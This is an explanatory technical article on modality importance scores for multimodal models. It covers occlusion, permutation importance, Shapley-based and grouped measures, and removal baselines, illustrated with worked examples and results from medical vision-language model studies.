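# Measuring how much a model relies on each input modality by simulating its absence

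## What a modality importance score measures

A modality importance score measures how much a machine-learning model depends on one of its input modalities. A modality is a kind or source of input, such as an image, text, an audio track or a table of laboratory values. To compute the score, an analyst simulates the absence of one modality in a model that uses several and measures what changes.

A model might receive a chest X-ray and a written radiology report and classify the chest as normal or abnormal. Even if the model is right most of the time, a hospital would want to know whether the X-ray contributes at all, because a report can be wrong or out of date. The answer alone doesn't show which input produced it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which is about how people use advice from such systems, also notes that merged advice may rest on a single input without any outward sign.

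Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, tested eight models on this task. They used 1,000 cases, half of them abnormal, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, produced these results:

| Input to GPT-5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| X-ray and report | 0.83 |
| Report alone | 0.83 |
| X-ray alone | 0.67 |
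| Report, with an X-ray from the opposite class | 0.82 |
| X-ray, with a report from the opposite class | 0.18 |

Removing the X-ray did not lower the model's performance, and substituting an X-ray that contradicted the report lowered it by only one point. Yet the model reached 0.67 from the X-ray alone, so it can get some information from the image but barely does when a report is present. *ModaLens* (Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues, 2026) notes that the labels in this collection of X-rays come from the reports, so a model that follows the report will tend to agree with the label whatever the image shows.

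### The general form of a score

A trained model is a function whose internal numbers were fixed during training. It turns an input into a prediction, which may be a bare answer ("abnormal") or a probability (0.9 for "abnormal"). Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Loss is a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from the correct answer. The common logarithmic loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so it penalizes a confident error far more than a hesitant one.

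Let $M$ be the set of all modalities and $v(S)$ some behaviour of the model when only the modalities in $S$ are present, with higher values for better performance. The score of modality $m$ is then

$$\text{score}(m) = v(M) - v(M \setminus \{m\}).$$

When the behaviour is accuracy and a modality is removed by omitting it, GPT-5's score for the X-ray is 0.83 − 0.83 = 0, and its score for the report is 0.83 − 0.67 = 0.16. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) build their measure on this difference in *Perceptual Score*. They point out that it can be negative, when a modality misleads the model and accuracy rises without it.

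Every modality importance score depends on three choices: how to remove an input, which model behaviour to measure and how to summarise the result. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identified these choices as the structure shared by 26 existing methods.

Most models need something in every input slot, so an analyst has to choose how to remove a modality. The analyst can fill the slot with zeros, an average, another patient's X-ray or a generated substitute, or can retrain the model without the modality. This choice greatly affects the score. For GPT-5, the report's importance score is 0.16 when the report is missing and 0.65 when a contradictory report replaces it. The first score measures what the model loses without a report, while the second measures how far a wrong report can mislead it.

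Suppose a patient's chest is abnormal and the model gives "abnormal" a probability of 0.9 with the X-ray and 0.6 without it. The answer stays the same, so a score based on accuracy is zero, but the raw output has dropped by 0.3 and the logarithmic loss has risen from 0.11 to 0.51. Gaps like this are common in practice. When Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues swapped the X-rays shown to MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, but kept the reports the same, the yes-or-no answer changed in 4.7% of 44,786 trials. The difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" moved by more than 0.5 in 32.2% of them. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) attributes inconsistent findings in earlier work to the dependence on accuracy and argues for scores that don't use it. A score based on raw output can also be calculated without knowing the correct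 answers, but it doesn't show whether the modality made the prediction better or worse.

Even with two modalities, the score depends on how their effects are summarized. Removing the X-ray from the pair does not lower GPT-5's accuracy, but adding it to an empty input raises accuracy from the guessing level of 0.5 to 0.67, a gain of 0.17. A Shapley value, which averages a modality's added value over all orders of adding the modalities, would put the X-ray at about 0.085. Other scores divide each modality's effect by the total, so that the shares add up to one. *What are You Looking at?* (Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues, 2025) does this with changes in raw output. Shares are easy to compare across models, but they hide the size of the total effect, since they add up to one even when the output hardly responds to any input.

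### Reliance and informativeness

The "importance" of a modality can mean either reliance, which is how much a particular trained model uses the modality, or informativeness, which is how much information about the answer the best possible model could get from it.

Models trained on the same data can rely on a modality to very different degrees. Gapp and colleagues trained four architectures on the same X-rays and clinical reports and found image shares of 0.02, 0.13, 0.18 and 0.59. The models with the lowest and highest shares performed about equally well, with mean AUCs (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.904 and 0.892 respectively. A reader who saw only one of these models would be misled about how much X-rays contribute to the task.

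Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prefer the term "model reliance" for this reason. They define it as the model's expected loss after scrambling the input, divided by its original expected loss. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means scrambling doubles the loss. An input that matters to one good model may not matter to another, so they also propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a given class that predict nearly as well as a reference model.

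For informativeness, Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, keep the subtraction but replace the trained model with an ideal one. Let $V$ measure how well a function predicts in the whole population, let $f^*$ be the best possible predictor from all modalities, and let $f^*_{-m}$ be the best possible predictor that ignores $m$. Then

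$$\text{informativeness}(m) = V(f^*) - V(f^*_{-m}).$$

This quantity is never negative, because the best predictor can ignore a useless input. It measures only what the modality adds to the others. By this definition, an X-ray has an informativeness of zero if the report already states everything it shows, even if a radiologist could see a lot in it. The ideal predictors are unknown, so analysts estimate them by training flexible models with and without the modality.

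Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, work out how far apart the two quantities can be. Let $\hat f$ be a fitted model and $\hat f_{-m}$ its counterpart without $m$, whose predictions depend on the remaining modalities alone. Under squared-error loss,

$$\text{reliance} - \text{informativeness} = \lVert \hat f_{-m} - f^*_{-m} \rVert^2 - \lVert \hat f - f^* \rVert^2,$$

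where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the average squared distance between two sets of predictions. The first term grows when removal damages the model more than the missing information can explain, and it inflates the score. The second grows when the full model falls short of the ideal, for instance by failing to exploit the modality, and it pulls the score down. The two kinds of importance agree when both fitted predictors come close to the best possible ones.

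How much a model relies on a modality can differ greatly from how informative that modality is. In an invented example, half of a hospital's patients are ill, and a shadow on the X-ray matches the diagnosis in 90% of cases. The model also receives a scanner code, which is 0 or 1 equally often and is unrelated to illness at this hospital. The model was trained on data from another hospital, where the code matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases, and it answers from the code alone.

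At the new hospital, the model is right half the time. Shuffling the X-rays among patients changes none of its answers, so its reliance on the X-ray is zero. The X-ray's informativeness, measured by accuracy, is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. Shuffling the codes changes half of the answers, although the code is useless here. An accuracy-based score would also miss this dependence, because accuracy is 0.50 before and after the shuffle. On the old hospital's data, the same model's accuracy-based score for the code would be 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. A reliance score therefore describes a model on a particular dataset and can change when either one does.

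Which quantity to prefer depends on what the user wants to learn. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) contrasts a scientist with an engineer. If two genes carry the same information about a disease, the scientist wants both to count as important, while the engineer, who is checking a particular model, wants to credit only the gene that the model uses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes the same distinction between applicants who want to know why a model made its prediction about them and researchers looking for the genes behind a biological outcome.

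### One prediction or a whole dataset

A doctor wants to know whether the X-ray affected the model's answer for a particular patient, while a regulator is more likely to ask how the model behaves in general. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) calls these settings local and global. Within each setting, it also distinguishes between the model and the data, so "importance" can mean four different things.

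Gat and colleagues first compute a local score for each patient. Suppose a model answers correctly for one patient, and the analyst then replaces that patient's X-ray with X-rays from five other patients, one after another. If the answer stays correct three of the five times, the X-ray's score for that patient is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The dataset score is the average over all patients, up to a scaling factor.

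An average score can hide how much a modality affects individual cases. If the X-ray corrects the model's answer for ten patients and makes it wrong for ten others, the mean accuracy score is zero, the same as for a model that never used the image. Individual cases can also differ from the mean when no effects cancel out. In one of Gapp and colleagues' models, the image had an average share of 0.13, but its share was 0.24 for a patient whose report mentioned a catheter. In the *ModaLens* experiment, when MedGemma-27B had no report and no instruction on how to phrase its answer, swapping the X-ray changed 17.07% of answers overall. For two of the fourteen questions it changed none, because the model answered "yes" to nearly everything. For nine others it changed between 16.8% and 32.0%.

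### Use and correct use

A model can respond to an image and still get nothing useful from it. To test whether models were getting useful information from chest X-rays, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, replaced each X-ray once with another patient's X-ray that had the same label for the finding in question and once with one that had the opposite label. A model that reads the finding correctly should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

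Gemma-4-26B changed 22.3% of its correct answers under the same-label swap and 53.6% under the opposite-label swap, so its answers at least partly followed the finding. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 13.6% and 15.0%, so the image affected its answers but the image's label hardly did. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question and changed none of its answers. A score that only counted changed answers would correctly show that the Mistral model used the X-ray, but that would not be a reason for clinicians to trust its answers.

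Accuracy is no more reliable as a guide to how much a model relies on images. A language model given the questions without the images scored 55.3% on the whole question set, higher than both the Mistral and the LLaVA-Med models. It scored 91.8% on a subset in which every finding was present, where always answering "yes" would have scored 100%.

Low use of a modality is not always a fault. When explicitly instructed to answer yes or no, MedGemma-27B changed 20.94% of its answers after an image swap if it had no report, and 4.26% if it had one. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues observe that a report is an expert's reading of the image, and that deferring to an accurate one may be rational. Their measurements show that the model relies less on the image when it has a report. Whether that harms patients depends on how often the reports are wrong, which can't be determined without independent readings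 of the images.

### Decisions that the scores serve

Gat and colleagues wanted to detect shortcuts, which are patterns in a dataset that let a model answer correctly without the skill the designers meant to test. On SocialIQ, a set of questions about social situations in videos, they found that the sentiment of a statement often gave away whether it was correct, so a model could do well from the text alone. They also found that newer, more accurate models for answering questions about images tended to rely on the images less than their predecessors did. Reliance is the right thing to measure here because the question is whether a particular model uses a shortcut.

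A benchmark audit uses the score to look for flawed questions. *MMGist* (2026) reports that language models without access to the images correctly answered 66.7% of the items in AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% of those in MMMU, a test of expert knowledge. Lucky guesses account for part of both figures. Another benchmark, MMStar, was filtered to remove questions that models could answer without the image. Even so, *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that on 303 of MMStar's 1,500 questions, a pool of models was exactly as accurate without the image as with it. Equal accuracy alone does not prove that the text gives away the answer, because models that fail both with and without the image also produce a difference of zero.

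Deciding which sensor or medical test is worth collecting depends on how informative each one is. An existing model may rely heavily on a test that a retrained model could do without. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) therefore refitted its models after dropping each sensor in turn. Only the loss of EEG, the recording of brain activity, made predictions of overall awareness significantly worse. Each comparison used only ten scores, so the other sensors may matter more than the test could show. An extra input can also make a real model worse, although it could not hurt an ideal one. In *Interpretable Multimodal Gesture Recognition for Drone and Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (2026), the best combination of sensors on the harder of two test splits left out the capacitive sensor.

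The benefit of a modality then has to be weighed against the burden of obtaining it. *SAGEAgent* (2026), which predicts survival in patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, measures burden in terms of money, delay, invasiveness and infrastructure, and assigns pathology 0.53 of the burden of a full work-up and radiology 0.14. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) lists an abdominal CT scan as costing $800 and delivering 8 millisieverts of radiation, and a biopsy as costing $1,500, taking an hour and having the highest rating on a five-point scale of invasiveness. Feng (2026), in *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, cites a review of 97 studies in which multimodal models beat single-source ones in 91% of cases, but argues that a health system needs more evidence than a gain in accuracy before it pays for the extra test. The predicted probabilities must match the observed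 frequencies, the new information must improve decisions at the thresholds that clinicians use, and a prospective study must eventually confirm the benefit.

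## How the scores relate to occlusion, permutation importance and other attribution methods

Modality importance scores derive from attribution methods, which assign parts of a model's output or performance to parts of its input. The two most closely related methods are occlusion, which comes from image recognition, and permutation importance, which comes from work on decision trees. Both began as ways to score features, meaning small pieces of an input such as a patch of an image or a single blood test. A modality can contain thousands of features, and there is more than one way to combine their scores into a score for the modality.

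### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image classifier recognises an object or guesses from its surroundings. They covered part of a photograph with a grey square, ran the classifier again, moved the square and repeated this across the whole picture. Let $f_c(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for image $x$, and let $x_{r \to b}$ be the image after a baseline value $b$, here grey, has replaced region $r$. The region's score is

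$$\text{occlusion}(r) = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{r \to b}).$$

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when a square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature detector in the network's top convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. High activity inside a model is therefore not a reliable sign of what its answer depends on.

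The sign of the score also matters. *Grad-CAM* (2016) treats a positive score as evidence for the class, and a negative one as a hint that the region shows something the model could confuse with that class. The method doesn't determine the size of the squares, so the paper tried widths from 10 to 90 pixels and chose 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps.

When the occluding square covers the entire image, occlusion becomes a modality importance score. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Phyllodes Tumor Classification from Ultrasound and Clinical Data* (2025) uses it this way for a model that predicts whether a tumour is malignant. For each patient, the paper sets either the ultrasound image or the clinical data to zero, records how much the predicted probability changes, and divides each change by the sum of the two. The image's share averaged 63% and the clinical data's 37%.

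### Permutation importance

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Fisher and colleagues extended it to any model, and their "model reliance" is its ratio form. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the trained model's average loss on test data.
2. Shuffle the values of one feature across the examples and leave everything else in place.
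3. Measure the loss of the same model on the altered data.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second, then repeat with new shuffles and average the results.

Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, write the difference as

$$\text{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}), Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(X), Y)\big],$$

where $L$ is the loss, $Y$ the correct answer, $X_{-j}$ all features except $j$, and $\tilde X_j$ a copy of feature $j$ that has the same distribution but no connection to the answer or to the other features.

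Suppose a model predicts a hospital stay in days as twice a severity grade, and three patients with grades 1, 2 and 3 stay for 2, 4 and 6 days, so the model's squared error is zero. If a shuffle swaps the grades of the second and third patients, the predictions become 2, 6 and 4, and the mean squared error rises to (0 + 4 + 4)/3 ≈ 2.7. Swapping the first and third patients' grades instead gives 10.7. The average over all six possible orders, including the original one, is 5.3. The error from a single shuffle of a small dataset can be far from this average, so the fourth step repeats the process.

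Shuffling uses only values that occur in the data, so it needs no baseline value. Gat and colleagues chose it for the Perceptual Score because it has no settings to tune. Their score is permutation importance applied to a whole block of features, using accuracy instead of a loss. However, shuffling also breaks the modality's links to the other inputs, which can produce combinations that no real patient has.

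Occlusion explains one prediction, whereas permutation importance describes performance over a dataset.

### The removal framework

Covert and colleagues describe 26 methods, including occlusion and permutation importance, by how each one removes features, what model behaviour it explains and how it summarises each feature's influence. They represent removal with a function $F(x_S)$ that makes a prediction from only the features in a set $S$. $F$ must agree with the original model when $S$ contains every feature, and the values of features outside $S$ must never affect it. Setting those features to zero meets both conditions, with $F(x_S) = f(x_S, 0)$. Other options are to average the model's predictions over many replacement values or to train a separate model for each set of features.

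Attribution methods that remove features can measure the effect on a prediction, the loss on that prediction or the loss over a dataset. They can summarise the results as the effect of removing one feature from the full set, the effect of adding it to an empty set, a Shapley value, or the coefficients of a simple model fitted to many removals. Some methods select a small set of features that preserves or destroys the prediction instead of computing scores.

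Permutation importance and refitting without a feature measure the same model behaviour and summarise it in the same way, so any disagreement between them must come from how they remove the feature. Occlusion and PredDiff also differ only in removal, since occlusion replaces features with zeros and PredDiff replaces them with values that are plausible given the other features. The choices of removal method, behaviour and summary are largely interchangeable, and in *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) built and compared more than 60 new methods by recombining them.

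Methods in the same category can still produce different scores. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a package for computing importance scores, give formulas for permutation importance and for SAGE, a method that applies Shapley values to a model's loss. One version of SAGE draws replacement values from the same distribution as permutation importance. But permutation importance averages the losses over the replacements, while SAGE averages the predictions first and then computes one loss. For example, if the model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.9 with one replacement and 0.1 with another, the average logarithmic loss is 1.20. Averaging the predictions first gives a probability of 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69.

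Two of the main modality scores use Shapley values. *SHAPE* (2022) computes them for whole modalities, with accuracy as the behaviour. MM-SHAP, a score for models that combine images and text, computes a Shapley value for each image patch and piece of text, then adds up the values within each modality. The table shows where these scores fit in the framework.

| Score | What it removes | Behaviour | Summary |
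|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One image region, by covering it with a baseline value | Class probability | Change for each region |
| Permutation importance | One feature, by shuffling | Loss over a dataset | Change for each feature |
| Whole-modality occlusion | One modality, by setting it to zero | Class probability | Absolute change, often as a share |
| Perceptual Score of Gat and colleagues | One modality, by shuffling | Accuracy | Change for each modality |
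| Score of Gapp and colleagues | One patch, word or table entry at a time, by masking | Model output | Sum of absolute changes in each modality, as a share |
| *SHAPE* | Combinations of whole modalities | Accuracy | Shapley value of each modality |
| MM-SHAP | Combinations of patches and text pieces | Model output | Sum of absolute Shapley values in each modality, as a share |

### Adding up features or removing the whole modality

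The Perceptual Score and SHAPE remove a whole modality at once, while Gapp and colleagues' score and MM-SHAP add up the contributions of its individual features. Two small examples show why these approaches often give different numbers.

Suppose a model looks for a sign of disease that appears in two patches of an image, and either patch is enough. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be 1 when the sign is visible in a patch and 0 when the patch is hidden, and let the output be $\min(1, p_1 + p_2)$. With both patches visible, the output is 1. Hiding either patch alone leaves it at 1, so each patch scores 0 and the scores sum to 0. Hiding both lowers the output to 0, so the image as a whole scores 1. Summing the patches' occlusion scores would therefore miss the model's dependence on the image.

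The second model outputs $p_1 - p_2$. Both values are again 1, so the output is 0. Hiding the first patch changes the output to −1, and hiding the second changes it to 1. Each patch therefore has an absolute score of 1, and these scores sum to 2. Hiding both patches leaves the output at 0, so the block score is 0.

The two examples fail for different reasons. *MULTIVIZ* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) defines an interaction between two inputs as any dependence that no sum $g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2)$ can reproduce. The first model has an interaction, because the effect of one patch depends on whether the other is visible. The second model has none. Its signed scores, 1 and −1, correctly add up to 0, and the mismatch appears only because the summary discards the signs. If an output is a sum of separate contributions and the signs are kept, the occlusion scores of the features always add up to the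 effect of hiding the whole block.

Keeping the signs is not always better. The second model does use the image, because hiding it for a patient with $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0$ would change the output from 1 to 0. For the patient in the example, the two patches cancel out and give the same output as a blank image, so the block score misses a dependence that the absolute sum detects. Averaging the absolute values of the block scores over many patients would usually reveal it.

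Cases like the first example are common in images, where neighbouring regions show much the same thing. Gapp and colleagues acknowledge that masks can be too small to affect the output, in which case their score underestimates the image's contribution. They divided CT scans of head and neck tumours into only eight blocks each, because smaller blocks did not hide enough of the tumour. They also argue that making patches larger than necessary hardly changes the result, but this can't be true of every model. In the first example, using one patch instead of two raises the score from 0 to 1.

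### Modalities of different sizes

Differences in the number of features also make modalities harder to compare. In one of Gapp and colleagues' experiments, a retinal photograph consisted of 240 patches, while the accompanying patient record had seven entries. Summing the feature scores gives the larger modality more chances to accumulate small effects. Averaging them removes that advantage, but it also lowers a modality's score for every uninformative feature it contains.

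Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification*, use an average. Their model combines brain measurements from MRI with demographic data, a genetic risk factor and markers from spinal fluid. They shuffle one feature at a time and record the absolute change in each patient's logarithmic loss. For a modality $k$ with a set of features $M_k$, and with $p_{i,f}$ as the change for patient $i$ and feature $f$, the modality's importance for that patient is

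$$m_{i,k} = \frac{1}{|M_k|} \sum_{f \in M_k} |p_{i,f}|.$$

They then average over patients and rescale the results so that all modalities add up to 1.

Dividing by $|M_k|$ can reverse the ranking of modalities without changing any feature's score. Suppose a scan supplies 100 measurements with a score of 0.01 each, and a genetic test supplies one value with a score of 0.05. Summing the scores within each modality gives the scan 1.00 and the genetic test 0.05, so the scan has 95% of the total. Averaging them gives the scan 0.01 and the genetic test 0.05, so the scan has 17% of the total.

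When a modality is missing for a patient, the Alzheimer's study multiplies the model's stated uncertainty by 1 + 0.4 × that modality's share. With the invented numbers, a missing scan would raise the uncertainty by 38% under summing and by 7% under averaging. In the study's validation data, the adjustment slightly raised accuracy on the predictions that remained after the most uncertain were discarded, from 0.893 to 0.900, although it also led to a few more patients being discarded. Only the spinal-fluid markers were often missing in those data, so the result is weak evidence about whether an average is the right way to weigh a scan.

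In another experiment in the study, which comes closer to removing the whole scan at once, Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues kept only one brain measurement, the thickness of the cortex in one part of the temporal lobe, and marked all the others as missing. On test patients from the cohort used for training, the AUC fell from 0.90–0.92 to 0.76–0.80, depending on the model. The authors emphasise how much performance remains. The drop also shows that the other brain measurements together matter a good deal, which an average of their separate scores could easily hide.

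Dividing by size can mislead even with a proper block score. Some earlier work on feature groups divides each group's importance by its number of features, on the grounds that the smaller of two equally important groups is preferable. Au and colleagues tested this on simulated data with one group of six features and another of two. Two features in the large group and one in the small group had equal effects on the answer, and the rest had none. The large group correctly scored about twice as high as the small one. Dividing by size would give the large group 2/6 ≈ 0.33 and the small group 1/2 = 0.50, so the small group would rank first despite carrying half as much information.

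### Measures for groups of features

Au and colleagues avoid adding up features by treating the group as the unit from the start. Their measures apply directly to modalities. Let $L(S)$ be the model's expected loss when the groups in $S$ keep their true values and all other features are shuffled together, so that each example receives its replacement values from one other example. For a group $G$, with $M$ as the set of all groups, two measures need only the trained model:

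$$\text{shuffle the group: } L(M \setminus G) - L(M), \qquad \text{shuffle everything else: } L(\varnothing) - L(G).$$

One permutation measure shuffles a group of features and measures how much worse the model performs when all the other features are left intact. A second shuffles the other features and measures how much the group helps when it is the only informative input. Two further measures refit the model instead of shuffling. One trains a new model without the group and compares it with the full model. The other trains a model on the group alone and compares it with a model that always predicts the average.

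Refitting takes more computation and measures a different kind of importance. Burk and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance to one fixed model from its importance to a learning algorithm, which can compensate for a missing input during training. Fisher and colleagues make the same distinction and call the second quantity "algorithm reliance". Burk and colleagues see little use in training a model on a single feature, but more in training one on a group of features. Au and colleagues suggest training on one group alone when a hospital can afford only one source of data, such as a single medical device.

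To compare the measures, Au and colleagues simulated 1,000 examples with three groups of ten features. The answer was $2U + V$ plus a little noise, where $U$ and $V$ are independent random signals with a variance of 1. The first group consisted of noisy copies of $U$, the second was a near-exact copy of the first, and the third consisted of noisy copies of $V$. A support vector machine, a standard type of predictor, produced these scores, measured as changes in squared error:

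| Measure | Group 1 | Group 2 (near-copy of group 1) | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the group | 2.64 | 2.57 | 1.75 |
| Shuffle everything else | 6.04 | 5.90 | 1.76 |
| Refit without the group | −0.01 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Refit on the group alone | 3.93 | 3.93 | 0.58 |

The first two groups are the most important when scored by shuffling, but they score zero when the model is refitted without each group in turn, and only the third group matters. Both results are correct because the trained model uses both copies, while a new model would need only one. Au and colleagues recommend refitting when groups are correlated because they consider it less misleading. But someone who discarded both groups because each scored zero would lose the strongest signal in the data, as the last row shows.

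The score of 6.04 is larger than the entire error of a model that always predicts the average, which equals the variance of the answer, about 5. A model with shuffled inputs does worse than this because it still makes confident predictions, but for the wrong examples. Scores that start from fully shuffled data therefore include the recovery from this extra error.

When the behaviour is a loss, separate scores can also fail to add up to the joint effect even if the model's output is a plain sum with no interaction. Suppose that in the simulation the model takes half of the first signal from each copy and predicts $U_1 + U_2 + V$, where $U_1$ and $U_2$ both equal $U$. Shuffling one copy adds an expected squared error of 2. Shuffling both together doubles each error, so the added loss is four times as large, or 8. The separate scores add up to only 4, half of the joint effect.

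Scoring each group as a unit does not make groups fully comparable either. In another simulation, Au and colleagues gave three groups the same influence on the answer but varied how strongly the features within each group were correlated. When they measured importance by shuffling, the group with the weakest internal correlation scored, on average, less than half as high as the group with the strongest. The gap was wider for a random forest than for a support vector machine. They suggest that the models may have learned less from the loosely correlated group. If so, the scores describe reliance accurately but should not be read as measures of how informative each group is. An image could similarly score higher than an equally informative table of unrelated laboratory values, because neighbouring pixels are highly correlated.

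With only two modalities, the two shuffling measures contain much the same information. Removing the image leaves the text, so the image's first score and the text's second score both depend on the loss with text alone, and they always add up to $L(\varnothing) - L(M)$. *Loud or Silent?* (2026), a framework for finding failures in clinical models, makes a similar point and therefore adds a third modality to its example. The model used heart ultrasound, an electrocardiogram (ECG) and simulated laboratory values for 225 test patients. Used alone, they gave average errors of 9.7, 12.9 and 13.4. Leaving each one out of the full set raised the error by 3.8, 0.9 and 0.7. The two kinds of measurement are separate here, and both rank the ultrasound as most important. That ordering was built into the simulation, so the example shows that the method can recover a known answer under easy conditions.

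### LIME, gradients and attention

Other popular attribution methods also score parts of an input, but those scores do not measure what happens when a modality is absent.

LIME makes many copies of an input with different features hidden, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model whose coefficients are the scores. It therefore belongs in the removal framework and differs from occlusion only in how it summarizes the outputs. In the example where either of two patches is enough, the model outputs 0 with neither patch and 1 with one or both. A linear fit that weights the four possible copies equally gives each patch a score of 0.5. LIME normally gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and as the weight of the copy with neither patch shrinks, both scores approach 0. The scores therefore depend on how far from the original input the linear model is meant to hold.

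Gradient methods replace removal with a very small change. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) describes the basic version, which approximates the score of class $c$ for images $I$ close to the original as $S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b$. The slopes $w$ show how quickly the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, which can differ greatly from the effect of hiding the pixel. For example, if the output is $\min(1, 2p)$ and the pixel's brightness $p$ is 1, the slope is zero because a small change in $p$ doesn't affect the output, but hiding the pixel by setting $p$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

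Slopes are also hard to compare across modalities because they depend on units. Expressing a laboratory value in grams instead of milligrams multiplies its slope by 1,000 without changing the model's predictions, and there is no natural way to convert grams into shades of grey. Multiplying each slope by the input's value removes the units, but if the function is curved, the result may still differ from the effect of removing the input.

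These methods can be useful within one modality. Liang and colleagues used gradients, LIME and Shapley values to show which words or image regions influenced a model's answers to questions about images, then asked people to predict those answers. People who saw only these attributions were right 55% of the time, compared with 65% for those who also saw which words interacted with which image regions. With three people in each condition, the difference is only suggestive, but it fits the argument above that separate scores leave out part of what a model does.

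Attention weights come from inside the model. Many modern networks divide their input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and repeatedly update each token with information from the others. In the usual notation,

$$\text{attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The matrices $Q$ and $K$ determine how well each pair of tokens matches, $d$ is the length of their rows, and the softmax function turns the matches into positive weights that add up to 1 for each token. The output is a weighted average of the rows of $V$, which hold the information to be passed on. The total weight on all image tokens may not measure the image's importance.

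An attention weight shows only how much of a token's value enters the average, regardless of what that value is. If an image token has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, and a text token has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5, the result is 0.5, all from the text. Later layers may also not use the result. After the first few layers, a token at an image position may already contain information from the text, so its position no longer identifies a modality. Gapp and colleagues chose occlusion because of earlier findings that neither attention nor gradients are sufficient to measure a modality's importance.

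## Choosing how to simulate a missing modality

A removal-based score, unlike gradients and attention weights, depends on what the model receives in place of the missing modality. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) tested several vision-language models on a task about possessive words, and the removal method that left accuracy highest differed between models. GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.703 with no image, 0.633 with an empty image and 0.266 with an unrelated one. Ovis2-8B, a smaller model, scored 0.484 with no image and zero in the other two conditions. Ovis2-4B scored highest with an unrelated image, at 0.312, compared with 0.070 with an empty image and 0.023 with no image.

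### Omitting the input

The most direct method is to leave the modality out. Many vision-language models accept a prompt without an image, and a model that sums a separate term for each modality can drop one. This takes one extra run per example and no training. It shows how well the existing model works with the remaining modalities, which matters if a scanner fails or nobody orders a test.

Some models can't run without every input, so *Seeing without Looking* (2026) uses a black image of fixed size for its "no-image" condition. Two papers' "no-image" scores may therefore come from different removal methods.

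Omitting a modality can also change the form of an answer. Lotfinia and colleagues first limited answers to 10 tokens when they withheld the X-ray, but 2,103 of Gemma-4-26B's outputs reached the limit without giving an answer. They regenerated those outputs with a limit of 64 tokens, because counting them as errors would have inflated the X-ray's importance. Some models also describe an image they were not given.

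A model that combines modalities may also handle a missing one badly. *Lluna* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared combinations of pretrained single-modality models with one of those models on its own. As the other modalities went missing, the combinations' advantage shrank, and sometimes they did worse than the single model, whose input had not changed. If a model without its X-ray does worse than a model built for reports alone, part of the X-ray's score comes from poor handling of the missing input, not from lost evidence.

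### Zeros, averages and blank images

If a model requires an input for every modality, the analyst can insert a baseline value, such as zeros, the dataset average, a black image or an empty string. The baseline can replace the raw input or its embedding, the list of numbers the model converts it into. This again takes one run per example. The score measures how the output changes when the baseline replaces the real input, which matches the effect of absence only if the model treats the baseline as uninformative.

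Replacing a modality's values with zeros often does not represent missing data. Zero previous hospital admissions describes a healthy patient, while a blood pressure of zero means the patient has died. Many models receive measurements with the average already subtracted, so a row of zeros describes a patient who is average on every measurement. If most patients are healthy, this patient looks healthy too, which pushes the prediction towards "healthy". An average can also be a value no patient could have, such as 0.5 for a yes-or-no entry.

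Replacing an input with a baseline value also can't show the input's importance if it already equals that value. Suppose a model gives an ill patient a 0.90 probability of illness and a patient with average laboratory values 0.05. Replacing the laboratory values with the average changes the first prediction by 0.85 and leaves the second unchanged, although the model used the values for both patients. The same happens when an analyst blacks out the dark background of a brain scan.

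*Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) shows that a blank image and no image can produce very different results. The paper tested models that choose a driving action from a picture of the road. SmolVLM kept the same action on 90.3% of frames when a grey rectangle replaced the picture, but on only 9.7% when there was no image. The model mostly depends on receiving some image, so testing only with the image omitted would overstate how much it depends on the view of the road.

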